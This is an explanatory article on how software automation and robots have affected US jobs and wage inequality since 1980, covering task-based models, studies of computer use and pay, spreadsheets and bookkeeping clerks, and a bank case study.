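# Job loss and inequality from software automation since the 1980s, compared with robots

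## What counts as software and as a robot, and how job loss and inequality are measured

Software automation is the use of computer programs to do work that people used to do. It spread through American offices and factories from about 1980, as firms bought spreadsheets, databases, payroll packages and inventory programs, and it took over much of the routine work of clerks, bookkeepers and machine operators. Over the same decades, manufacturers adopted industrial robots, and the pay of highly educated Americans rose much faster than everyone else's. Economists have argued ever since about how much software contributed to this pay gap and how its effects compare with those of robots.

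Much of the argument over automation and jobs depends on how terms are defined. In a newspaper, "robot" can mean a welding arm, a checkout machine or a website, and "job loss" can mean several different outcomes for workers.

### Software, robots and other machines

The most careful definitions come from the US Census Bureau, which wrote them for its 2019 Annual Business Survey. The Bureau sampled over 300,000 firms (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022, *Automation and the Workforce*) and asked whether, between 2016 and 2018, they had used artificial intelligence, robotics, specialized software, dedicated equipment or cloud computing (computing power accessed over the internet).

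Software is any set of instructions that a computer runs. The Census Bureau uses a narrower category, specialized software, which it defines as "software dedicated to performing a particular business function". The program a dentist's receptionist uses to book appointments is an example. The Bureau's longer draft wording, printed in its *Findings and Recommendations for Cognitive Testing of the 2019 Annual Business Survey*, includes programs for accounting, billing, logistics, inventory and engineering design, but excludes word processors and spreadsheets. Excluding spreadsheets is a problem for studies of the period since 1980, because the spreadsheet was one of the programs that changed office work most. Under the draft wording, a small firm that calculated all its wages in Excel could truthfully answer that it used no specialized software.

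The survey has no category for algorithms. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that leads from some information to a result. One example is the usual American overtime rule, which pays the normal rate for the first 40 hours of the week and one and a half times that rate for the rest. Someone on $20 an hour who works 45 hours earns $800 plus $150. A clerk can follow these steps with a pencil, and payroll software follows them much faster. Most business software of the 1980s and 1990s followed rules that a programmer had written in advance. The Bureau classifies software that learns its rules from data as artificial intelligence instead.

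The survey defines robots as "automatically controlled, reprogrammable, and multipurpose machines". Industrial robots handle physical objects in production. For example, an arm that stacks boxes on pallets can be given a new program and gripper to load a cutting machine. The Bureau's robotics category also includes service robots, which clean floors, make deliveries or help surgeons, so its figures do not match the industrial robot counts that many researchers take from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body.

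Dedicated equipment can also run by itself, but it does one task that its makers fixed beforehand. Examples are bank cash machines, automatic retrieval systems in warehouses and computer numerically controlled (CNC) machine tools, which cut metal to a programmed pattern. A CNC tool can take a new program too, but it doesn't count as a robot because it only cuts. The Bureau draws a similar line in its separate survey of capital spending, which excludes cash machines, CNC equipment and self-service kiosks from spending on robots (Rinehart 2024, *ACES Robotics (Capitalized Expenditures for Robotic Equipment)*).

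These categories overlap in practice. When Bureau staff tested the draft questions on 18 businesses in Los Angeles and New York in 2018, many respondents had trouble separating specialized software from cloud computing. A payroll program that a firm rents online, for example, is both. Robots need software too, and about 90% of the firms that reported using robotics also reported using specialized software.

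An Economics Observatory article attributes more than half of the change in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to "robot-driven" changes in production. That term is too narrow for the research the article describes, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their preferred measure of automation, in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), combines the adoption of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery.

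### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Economists talk about tasks more than jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as calculating payroll deductions. A job is one position, and the person in it does a bundle of tasks. An occupation is all the jobs, across all employers, that involve roughly the same bundle.

*Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks*, a page on the US government's occupational database O*NET OnLine, lists 21 tasks for the occupation, including computing wages, collecting timecards, tracking leave, keeping up with tax law and answering employees' questions about their pay. It also lists nine common job titles, from Payroll Specialist to Timekeeper, which are counted as a single occupation in statistics. About 161,100 people worked in the occupation in 2024.

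Software takes over tasks. Suppose a department has four clerks who each spend half the week on timecards, arithmetic and leave records, and a timekeeping and payroll system now does that half. The clerks still have to find out why a warehouse worker's hours look wrong and explain a tax deduction to an angry employee. Economists' routine-task model explains why software took over the arithmetic first. The remaining work fills two jobs. The firm can dismiss two clerks, move two to other work, or keep all four and take on the payroll of a company it has just bought. The occupation shrinks only if enough employers choose one of the first two options.

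For the same reason, "exposure" to a technology is a poor guide to who will lose work. It usually means how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what a technology can do. Acemoglu and colleagues use it more broadly, to mean working at a firm that uses the technology, and report that 30.4% of US workers were at firms that used at least one of the five technologies to automate tasks. If a hospital automates its billing, that figure includes its surgeons and cleaners as well as its billing clerks. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* therefore treats such figures as an upper bound on the number of workers automation might affect.

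### What "job loss" covers

The plainest form of job loss is the layoff: the firm buys the system and dismisses two clerks.

A firm that automates clerical work may wait for two clerks to retire and not replace them, instead of dismissing anyone. Nobody has lost a job, but two people who would have started work there next year have to look elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo state that the displacement they study can occur without anyone losing a job, through moves within the firm or reduced hiring. Studies that follow only dismissed workers will therefore undercount the effect, and the people they miss will tend to be young.

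When enough of these decisions add up, the occupation shrinks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* counts 1,532,400 such jobs in 2025 and projects a 6% fall, or 85,600 jobs, by 2035. A shrinking occupation still hires, because workers retire and change careers. O*NET OnLine projects a decline for payroll clerks between 2024 and 2034 but still lists 13,000 openings. Changes in these counts over a few years can be misleading. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts full-time payroll clerks at 164,000 in 2001, 131,000 in 2002 and 143,000 in 2003. Changes in payroll software are unlikely to explain these swings. The figures come from a sample survey of households, and much of such a swing in a small occupation is probably noise.

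A worker can also lose pay without losing the job. If a clerk's wage rises by 2% in a year when prices rise by 3%, the real wage (what the pay will buy) falls by about 1%. Job counts don't measure this loss, though over thirty years it can cost the clerk more than a spell of unemployment would.

Finally, some people stop looking for work and so leave the labour force. The unemployment rate covers only people who have a job or are looking for one. If 95 of 100 people have a job and 5 are looking, the rate is 5%. If two of the five give up, the rate falls to 3 in 98, or about 3.1%, although nobody has found a job.

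Surveying employers does not solve these problems. In the 2019 survey, firms could say only whether a technology had raised, lowered or not changed their number of workers, not by how much, and the Census Bureau acknowledges that some may have been reluctant to report cuts even in confidence. In trial interviews, it was also unclear whether a question about workers' skills referred to new hires or existing staff. Even accurate answers can mislead, because a firm that automates cuts its costs, wins customers from its competitors and may hire more people as a result, while the competitors let people go. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that employment at adopting firms therefore looks better than employment in their industry as a whole.

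### Measures of pay and inequality

Labour demand is the amount of work employers want to buy at a given wage. The median payroll clerk earned $28.01 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-3051.00*. If a firm would have hired four clerks at that wage before buying a payroll system and would hire three afterwards, its demand for clerks has fallen by a quarter. Whether this leads to fewer jobs or lower pay depends on how easily the clerks can find other work.

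The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. A firm that pays $6 million in wages out of $10 million of value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) has a labour share of 60%. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, a firm's labour share falls when it hands tasks over to machines or software. If the firm instead becomes better at everything it does, it sells more and employs proportionally more people, and its labour share doesn't change. Researchers who have no direct record of automation therefore often treat a fall in the labour share as a sign of it.

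The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. If software becomes 10% cheaper relative to clerks, an elasticity of 1.5 means that firms use about 15% more software per clerk. That more than offsets the lower price, so software takes a larger share of the budget. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use only about 5% more software per clerk, and the clerks' share grows instead. Much of the dispute about cheap computers and wages is over whether the elasticity is above or below one, and for which workers.

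Two measures of inequality are common. The college wage premium is the gap between the average pay of college graduates and that of people who stopped at high school. If graduates earn $30 an hour and the others $20, the premium is 50%. The 90/10 ratio is the wage at the 90th percentile, which a tenth of workers exceed, divided by the wage at the 10th percentile, which a tenth fall below. Among payroll clerks in 2025, these wages were $39.11 and $18.99, a ratio of about 2.1 within a single occupation.

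The premium and the 90/10 ratio need not move together, because the premium compares education groups, while the ratio also reflects wage differences between people with the same schooling. The ratio also doesn't show whether top or bottom wages changed. It rises by 20% if top wages go up by 20% or if bottom wages drop by about 17%.

### US wages since 1980

Acemoglu and Restrepo start from a series by the economist David Autor that tracks real hourly wages in the United States from 1963 to 2017, separately for men and women at five levels of education. After 1980, real wages rose for people with a postgraduate degree and for women with a college degree, while those of the least educated stagnated or fell. Men without a high-school degree fared worst, with real earnings in 2017 15% below their 1980 level, even though the economy had grown much richer. The losses extended well beyond this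 group, and the Economics Observatory puts the fall for men without a college degree at 10% to 20% over the same period.

The 15% fall compares different groups of men, rather than following the same men over time. Far more Americans finish high school now than did the men who were working in 1980, so the group without a degree is smaller today and probably more disadvantaged to begin with. This change in the group may explain some of the fall, but is unlikely to explain all of it, since men who did finish high school also lost ground.

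Besides technology, possible explanations for job loss and inequality include imports, weaker unions and the minimum wage. The Economics Observatory estimates that the United States lost over one million manufacturing jobs in the decade after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Weaker unions can lower pay even in a job whose tasks have not changed. The minimum wage matters most for the lowest-paid workers, and Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose.

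Market power is harder to tell apart from automation because it also lowers the labour share. Jan De Loecker and Jan Eeckhout estimated that the average American firm charged 18% more than its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) in 1980 and 67% more in 2014, though other economists dispute the size of that rise. At those markups, a product that costs $100 to make, including $60 in wages, would sell for $118 in 1980 and $167 in 2014. Workers' share of the price would fall from 51% to 36%, even if the firm added no new machines or programs.

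Acemoglu and Restrepo tested several of these rival explanations. When they added market power, Chinese imports and the decline of unions to their analysis, the link they had found between automation and falling relative wages remained. This test depends on how well each rival cause is measured, and the causes also affect one another. A manufacturer may automate because it could not otherwise survive competition from cheap imports, and a weakened union is less able to bargain over the new machines.

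## Why computers took over routine tasks first

Economists at first explained the growing pay gap through education. During the 1980s the number of American college graduates rose, and so did their pay relative to other workers'. A larger supply would normally push pay down, so employers' demand for graduates must have grown faster than the supply. Economists usually attributed this to skill-biased technological change, meaning technology that raises the productivity of more educated workers, and demand for them, relative to others. Computers seemed the likely cause because they were spreading through offices in the same years.

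### Do computer users earn more?

The evidence that computers increased wage inequality was mostly indirect until Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, compared people who used a computer at work with similar people who did not. The computer users earned 10% to 15% more.

Krueger's 1991 working paper used data from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, which asked about computer use in October 1984 and October 1989. The share of workers who used a computer on the job rose from 24.6% to 37.4% between those dates. In 1989 computer users earned 38% more per hour than non-users. The gap was 21% after Krueger adjusted for schooling, experience, sex, union membership and several other characteristics, and about 11% among people in the same occupational group and industry.

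This gap might shrink further, since employers may have given computers to their best workers. Krueger checked for this in several ways. Compared with people who used no computer, those who used one only at home earned 7% more and those who used one only at work earned 18% more, so a general knack for computers doesn't seem to account for the whole premium. Secretaries with computers earned 9% more than other secretaries. Krueger also telephoned temporary employment agencies in four cities. On average, they put typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without.

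The wage premium for using a computer at work matters for inequality because college graduates were much more likely to use one. In 1989, 58% of them did, compared with 29% of people who had stopped at high school. An extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.6% more pay in 1984 and 8.6% more in 1989, a rise of 1.0 point. Once Krueger held computer use constant, the figures were 6.9% and 7.5%, a rise of 0.6 points. On that estimate, computers account for about 40% of the increase in the pay gain from schooling. The published article puts the share at between a third and a half.

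DiNardo and Pischke (1996) ran the same comparison in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, using three German surveys of nearly 30,000 workers each. The German wage premium for computer use was similar to the American one, at about 11% in 1979 and 17% in 1991–92. But the surveys also covered other tools. Workers who used a pen or pencil earned 11% to 13% more than those who didn't, and workers who used a telephone earned 12% to 14% more. People who sat at work earned about 10% more than people who stood, while workers who used hammers, screwdrivers and other hand tools earned about 10% less than those who didn't.

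Pencils are unlikely to have changed the wage structure in the 1980s, but people who used them at work tended to have office jobs and abilities that surveys do not record. Computer users were probably much the same people. DiNardo and Pischke also cite French research that followed individual workers over time. French computer users earned about 7% more than non-users, but workers who started using a computer gained less than 1%.

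The pencil comparison does not refute all of Krueger's evidence. He also had pay estimates from employment agencies for secretaries who differed only in their computer skills, though 83 agencies and one occupation cannot tell us much about pay across a whole country. More importantly, comparing users with non-users may be the wrong approach. If computers make analytical ability more valuable, employers have to pay able graduates more whether or not they use a computer at work, and the comparison misses most of the effect. The German data contain a hint of this. Nearly a tenth of workers in 1979 had computer skills that they did not use on the job, and they earned about 14% more than similar people without those skills. DiNardo and Pischke suspect that these workers earned more because of some other talent, such as enterprise, that led them to learn about computers in the 1970s.

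David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Krueger compared industries instead of individuals. They estimated that the spread of computers may explain 30% to 50% of the extra growth in demand for more-skilled workers since 1970, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?* But the timing is a problem for this explanation. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a Levy Economics Institute paper, finds that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s, yet by Krueger's count only a quarter of workers were using a computer even in 1984.

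### Rules that a programmer can write down

Even a firm link between computers and graduates' pay would not explain why it exists. Computers could just as well have made educated workers less valuable by doing their calculations for them. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) looked for the reason in the tasks computers perform.

A computer carries out stored instructions quickly and exactly. Autor and colleagues trace this principle to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Since then the real price of computing has fallen more than a trillionfold, but through the 1990s programmers still had to specify what the machine should do in every case.

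A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if people do not understand the rules well enough to program them. A routine task can still be hard for people. Many adults cannot work out the interest on a thirty-year loan, although the calculation is routine. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but nobody could write out the rules for doing either. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up this difficulty as "We can know more than we can tell".

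Autor and colleagues also split tasks into mental and manual ones, which gives four types:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service (such as a bank teller's). Computers replace much of this work. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people. Computers make these workers more productive. |
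| **Manual** | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of this work. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers do little either way. |

Factory owners had been mechanising repetitive manual work since the Industrial Revolution, but computers began to replace routine office work as well. Nineteenth-century office technology had increased the demand for clerks, because someone still had to process the extra information. Computers increased the amount of information too, but they could also process it.

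Non-routine mental work benefited from computers because it depends on routine work. A lawyer who can search every relevant case in an afternoon writes a better brief, and a manager with this morning's sales figures makes better decisions than one with last month's.

The boundaries in the table can move. A machine can replace a person in some tasks without copying everything the person does. Cash machines took over many of bank tellers' functions, though they cannot converse with customers. Firms can also make a task routine by making its surroundings more predictable. A machine that cannot find a part in a jumbled bin may be able to handle it if it always arrives in the same position. The table also leaves out systems that learn unwritten rules from examples.

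### A model with two tasks

To work out what cheaper computers would do to wages, Autor and colleagues wrote down a small model of an economy:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) × L_N^b

Q is output, L_R is the routine work that people do, L_N is the non-routine work they do, and C is computer capital, the routine work that computers do. All inputs are measured in units of work done, so a fast clerk supplies more L_R than a slow one. The model leaves out non-routine manual work because computers barely affect it.

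The model adds L_R and C together. A unit of bookkeeping adds the same amount to output whether a clerk or a computer does it, so the two are perfect substitutes. The model multiplies routine and non-routine work, so the economy needs some of each. The number b, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. Because that share stays fixed whatever happens to prices, the elasticity of substitution between routine and non-routine work is one.

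The price of computer capital falls over time for reasons outside the model, and the model's other results follow from this decline. If a firm can buy a unit of routine work from a computer for 50 cents, it will not pay a person more than 50 cents for the same unit. The wage for routine work therefore equals the price of computer capital.

Each input earns what its last unit adds to output, which depends on θ, the ratio of routine to non-routine work. The routine wage is (1−b) × θ^(−b), and the non-routine wage is b × θ^(1−b).

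If b = 0.5 and computer capital costs 0.50 a unit, the routine wage must also be 0.50, which makes θ equal to 1 and the non-routine wage 0.50. If the price of computer capital then falls to 0.25, the routine wage also falls to 0.25. Firms buy computers until θ reaches 4, and the non-routine wage doubles to 1.00. Non-routine workers are no more skilled than before, but each unit of their work is now combined with four times as much routine work.

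Workers then choose whichever kind of task pays them more. In the model everyone can do some of both, but in different proportions. Consider four invented workers, each of whom can do one unit of routine work an hour and who differ only in how much non-routine work they could do instead:

| Worker | Non-routine units an hour | Hourly pay when computer capital costs 0.50 | Hourly pay when it costs 0.25 |
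|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.50 (routine) | 0.80 (non-routine) |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 (routine) | 0.50 (non-routine) |
| C | 0.3 | 0.50 (routine) | 0.30 (non-routine) |
| D | 0.2 | 0.50 (routine) | 0.25 (routine) |

At the higher price, non-routine work pays better only for people who can do more of it than of routine work, so all four do routine work. At the lower price, it pays better for anyone who can do more than a quarter as much of it as of routine work, so A, B and C switch. A earns much more than before, but C earns 40% less, despite moving into expanding, better-paid work. D stays in routine work and loses half of their earnings. Because people leave routine work while the economy uses more of it, computers must supply all of the increase.

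College graduates are more often like A, and people without degrees are more often like D. In the model, this difference produces skill bias, as demand for graduates rises because they are better at the tasks that computers cannot do.

Workers like C also make the theory harder to test with pay data. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2001 working paper) points out that newcomers may be less good at non-routine work than the people already doing it, so average pay in non-routine jobs could fall even while the price of each unit of such work rises. The model also optimistically assumes that workers can switch tasks immediately, without retraining, moving house or being unemployed.

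### The test on US data, 1960 to 1998

To measure what people did at work for their test, Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US Department of Labor handbook whose examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 characteristics. They chose one rating for each of five types of task, dividing non-routine mental work into analytic and interactive tasks. They matched the ratings to census and household survey data on who held which job, and converted the scores into percentiles of the 1960 distribution, so the 1960 average for each type is 50.

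| Type of task | Rating that stands for it | 1970 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine mental | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | 46.2 | 41.3 |

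Routine mental and manual work both grew in the 1960s. Routine mental work began to decline in the 1970s, and routine manual work began to decline in the 1980s.

The ratings measure job tasks only roughly. The handbook's examples of finger dexterity include packing fruit and baking from a recipe, which are not among the easiest jobs to automate. When Autor and colleagues replaced each rating with a blend of several similar ones, the overall pattern held, but the link between computers and the fall in routine mental work was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

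The model predicts that industries with more routine work would adopt computers more, and they generally did. An industry whose share of routine tasks was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 had, on average, about 13 percentage points more of its workers using computers in 1997. But the routine share explains only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries, so other factors mattered a great deal.

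The next comparison covered changes within 140 industries, decade by decade. In the 1990s, routine mental work fell by about 3.6 points per decade within the average industry. The estimated fall for an industry with no growth in computer use was only 0.1 points. Non-routine analytic and interactive work grew fastest in the industries that were computerising fastest. The same calculation showed no significant relationship for any type of task in the 1960s, before computers were common, which suggests that the later link was not just a continuation of an older trend in these industries. Spending on other kinds of equipment and buildings explained very little of the change.

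Firms' hiring of more college graduates, who do less routine work, doesn't fully explain the decline in that work, because Autor and colleagues also found it among workers with the same level of education. Among high-school graduates, routine mental work fell by about 4 points per decade between 1980 and 1998, and the spread of computers accounted for the whole fall. The results for workers with some college were similar. For high-school dropouts and college graduates, the estimates pointed the same way but were too imprecise to rely on. College graduates were already doing so little routine work that it could not fall much further.

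Finally, the researchers compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the *Dictionary* to see whether the work within occupations had changed. For example, a 1976 government careers guide describes secretaries typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers, while the 2000 edition describes them training new staff and doing research on the internet. Across 470 occupations, routine mental work declined most where computer use grew most, but there was no such link for routine manual work. The comparison is limited because examiners re-rated occupations covering only 73% of workers, and they chose those occupations partly because they expected to find changes.

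### How much of the demand for graduates this explains

According to the abstract of the 2003 article, the model can explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. The article's own calculations support that figure only for 1980 to 1998. For 1970 to 1998 they give 20% to 25%, partly because they leave out changes within occupations, which could not be measured before 1977.

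To estimate how much computers raised demand for graduates, Autor and colleagues first estimated how many graduates an industry or occupation employs given its mix of tasks. They then used this to calculate the effect of the task changes that accompanied computerisation, and compared the result with the total growth in relative demand for graduates, which they inferred from pay and employment. From 1980 to 1998, relative demand grew by 3.8 log points a year (a log point is roughly 1%), of which computers added about 2.3.

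The 2001 working paper had put the share explained by computers at 30% for 1970–1998 and 40% for 1980–1998. The later version raised the 1980–1998 estimate to 60%, even though the contribution of computers fell from 2.8 log points a year to 2.3. The share rose because the total to be explained fell more, from 6.7 log points a year to 3.8. The researchers had also replaced raw scores with percentiles and re-estimated the link between tasks and schooling on newer data. The new contribution would be only about 34% of the old total, so the 60% is best read as one end of a wide range.

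Total demand for graduates grew by 4.7 log points a year in the 1980s but by only 2.8 in the 1990s. The part that came from computers moving people between occupations rose from 0.7 to 1.0 log points a year. Computers therefore contributed more in the decade when demand grew more slowly, so something else must have driven much of the growth in the 1980s.

Autor and colleagues call their calculation illustrative because a firm chooses its computers and its tasks together. A company that is reorganising its accounts department anyway may buy computers as part of the plan, and the calculation would attribute all of the resulting change in tasks to the computers.

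### What job advertisements add

The *Dictionary* is a poor guide to change within occupations because examiners rarely updated it. *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) instead uses newspaper job advertisements, which employers write anew when they have a job to fill. It sorts about 4.2 million advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe* between 1960 and 2000 by occupation and counts the words that refer to each type of task.

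In job ads, words for routine mental tasks fell from 1.01 per thousand in the early 1960s to 0.57 in the late 1990s. Words for routine manual tasks declined even more steeply, while words for interactive tasks rose from 3.36 per thousand to 5.83. Much of the change happened within occupations, as employers changed what they asked for in the same kind of job. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2020), the published version of this research, goes back to 1950 and finds a larger move away from routine work than earlier research had, with a substantial part of it within narrowly defined job titles.

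The advertisements came from newspapers in only two big cities, but the researchers found that they were spread across occupations in much the same way as jobs in the census. The wording is a bigger worry, because an employer who starts asking for "communication skills" may have changed the job or may just have picked up a common phrase.

Changes within occupations also matter for pay. Between 1960 and 2000, the 90/10 earnings ratio for men working full time rose by 42 log points, and Atalay and colleagues attribute 23 of those to changes in the tasks people did. When they held the content of each occupation fixed, as most earlier studies had, they could attribute only 4. Job advertisements do not show why a task disappeared, so some of the 23 points may be due to imports or new management methods rather than machines. Office software does not look like the main cause, because routine manual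 tasks account for 14 of the 23 points and interactive tasks for 9, while the routine mental tasks of clerks and bookkeepers made much less difference.

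## What software did to bookkeepers, clerks and bank tellers

A spreadsheet was once a large sheet of ruled paper. Bookkeepers wrote a firm's costs and income in the rows, gave each month a column, and carried the totals over to larger sheets. If a shop's rent turned out to be $100 a month higher than planned, the bookkeeper had to erase and rewrite 26 figures: twelve rents, twelve monthly totals, the year's total for rent and the grand total. The larger sheets then needed correcting too. One change could take a whole day, the Boston accountant Allen Sneider said in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*.

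### What the electronic spreadsheet removed

According to *A History of Microcomputer Spreadsheets* (Power, 2000), firms could buy accounting programs for mainframe computers from the 1960s, but these were slow and difficult to use. In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, wrote a prototype spreadsheet with five columns and 20 rows for a personal computer. His friend Bob Frankston turned it into a working product, VisiCalc, which went on sale for the Apple II in October 1979. A cell could hold a formula as well as a number, so when the user changed a figure such as the rent, the program recalculated every total that depended on it.

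By 1981 VisiCalc was selling about 30,000 copies a month. Lotus 1-2-3, which added charts and a simple database, came out in January 1983 and soon overtook it. The journalist Steven Levy (1984) expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs that year. Microsoft's Excel led the market for most of the 1990s.

Levy interviewed Don Jackson, a Cincinnati accountant with 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses. When a client asked what would happen if an interest rate rose from 15% to 18%, Jackson used to redo the whole sheet on a hand calculator, and an employee then checked each figure. Jackson said that 20 hours of such work now took 15 minutes. He could spend the time he saved on other clients or harder questions, but an employee who mainly checked sums had less other work to turn to.

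Clients also began to ask for more. Sneider, the Boston accountant, built a spreadsheet model for a client who was thinking of paying $12 million for a factory that made artificial turf. It showed what would happen if the factory added a production line, held more stock or raised wages. Few clients would have paid for so many versions of a calculation done on paper.

### Did the spreadsheet cut 400,000 jobs?

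Planet Money, an economics podcast from the American broadcaster NPR, found that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. The episode with these figures first ran in 2015, according to WUSF's *Episode 606* (2017).

Census data support the figure for clerks. Autor and Thompson (2025) estimate in *Expertise* that the number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, a loss of about 510,000. The decline is much more certain than the totals, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the same occupation at about 1.53 million in 2025, and bookkeeping is unlikely to have grown that much since 2018. One likely reason for the gap is that the Bureau counts jobs, so a bookkeeper who works for two small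 firms can count twice. The difference between the two estimates is as large as the loss Planet Money reported.

The figure for accountants is out of date. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis in which the number of accountants fell by 340,000 in five years, to 1.6 million, a loss of more than half the gain Planet Money found. Employers complain that they cannot find enough accountants, so the fall doesn't seem to reflect a collapse in demand.

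Even perfect counts of clerks could not show that the spreadsheet caused the decline, because nobody knows how many clerks there would have been without it. Total US employment grew by more than half between 1980 and 2018. If bookkeeping had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 2.5 million clerks in 2018. Measured against that figure, the loss is 1.4 million jobs rather than 510,000. But firms were also buying payroll packages, databases and complete accounting systems, and sending some clerical work abroad. Some of the shift may only be a change of job title, if employers now advertise for an accountant where they used to ask for a bookkeeper.

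The new accounting jobs generally went to different people from those who lost bookkeeping jobs. Most of the new jobs required a degree, so a bookkeeper who lost a job in 1985 could not simply move into one.

### One bank, two departments

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied how software changed clerical work at one of the 20 largest American banks, which they call Cabot Bank. They held 25 interviews with workers and managers over 15 months, watched people work and obtained the bank's records of pay and productivity. In 1994 the bank began photographing cheques and using software to read the amounts on them.

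The downstairs department handled ordinary deposits. Before 1994, each proof machine operator removed the staples from a bundle of cheques, typed in the amounts, added them up and looked for the mistake if the total didn't match the deposit slip. By 1999 the software could read the amount on about 57% of the cheques. The bank divided the remaining work into three jobs:

| Job in 1998 | Work | Hourly pay | Workers per million cheques |
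|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque preparer | Removing staples, turning cheques the same way | $9.51 | 16 |
| Keyer | Typing in amounts that the software could not read | $10 plus a bonus; $13.50 for the best | 15 |
| Image balancer | Finding errors in deposits that did not add up | $11.00 | 22 |

Proof machine operators had earned $10.03 an hour in 1998 dollars, and the bank had needed 67 of them for every million cheques it handled a day. It now needed 53 workers. It laid nobody off, because takeovers of other banks had raised the number of cheques from 1 million a day in 1988 to 2.8 million. The bank employed 148 workers, 40 fewer than it would have needed at the old rate.

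Upstairs, clerks dealt with the 3% of cheques that had a problem, such as an overdrawn account or an order to stop payment. Each clerk handled one type of problem and spent much of the day looking for paper cheques in boxes. Before the imaging system was running, managers gave each clerk responsibility for all the problems on a set of accounts. This change cut the number of workers needed from 650 to 530, and imaging then cut it to 470. The software directly accounted for only a third of the 180 lost jobs, so a simple comparison of staffing before and after would overstate its direct effect. However, the managers planned the new jobs with imaging in mind and might not have reorganized the work without it.

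After inflation, average pay upstairs rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour. About 30% of the clerks left every year, so the department could shrink without layoffs. High-school graduates had held almost all of the jobs that disappeared, according to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same three economists. Managers also began to recruit college graduates.

The same technology produced narrower jobs on one floor and broader ones on the other. Autor and colleagues think this happened because of how the tasks fit together. A clerk who sees an order to stop a payment can prevent a mistaken overdraft charge on the same account, but removing staples does not help a clerk find errors in a deposit. Managers also had some choice, since other banks with imaging kept the narrow jobs upstairs. The study covers only one bank, and its management supplied the pay and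 productivity figures, but few studies separate the effects of new software from those of new management so clearly.

### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Pay at Cabot Bank rose for clerks who no longer had to search for paper, and fell slightly for workers whose job was to remove staples. Autor and Thompson argue that, in general, automation's effect on a job depends on whether it removes the job's simple tasks or its expert ones.

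The theory makes two main assumptions. The first is that people who can do a hard task can also do any easier one, but not the reverse. The second is that workers must be able to do every task in their job that a machine does not do.

The model places tasks and workers on a scale of expertise from 0 to 1, with workers spread evenly along it. If a job's hardest task is at 0.4, only the 60% of workers above that point can hold it. Machines take over tasks from the bottom of the scale upwards. When they reach 0.3, the job still requires someone who can do the task at 0.4, but machines now do much of the supporting work, so that person produces and earns more. When machines pass 0.4, only tasks that anyone can do remain. Workers who lacked the expertise can now enter, so employment jumps and pay falls to the level of other unskilled jobs.

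Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of clerical occupations that both contained a lot of routine work in 1980:

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Recording transactions, basic bookkeeping | Checking stock against specifications, computing prices |
| Work that remained | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
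| Real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 (up 39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (down 13%) |
| Employment, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (down 32%) | 538,000 to 1.48 million (up 175%) |

In 1980 the inventory clerks earned 9% more than the accounting clerks. By 2018 the accounting clerks earned 46% more.

Pay and employment moved in opposite directions in both occupations, which changes in demand do not easily explain. Lower demand for accounting clerks should have reduced their pay along with their numbers, and higher demand for inventory clerks as warehouses grew should have raised their pay. The pattern is what would be expected if the pool of people able to do the work had shrunk for accounting clerks and grown for inventory clerks.

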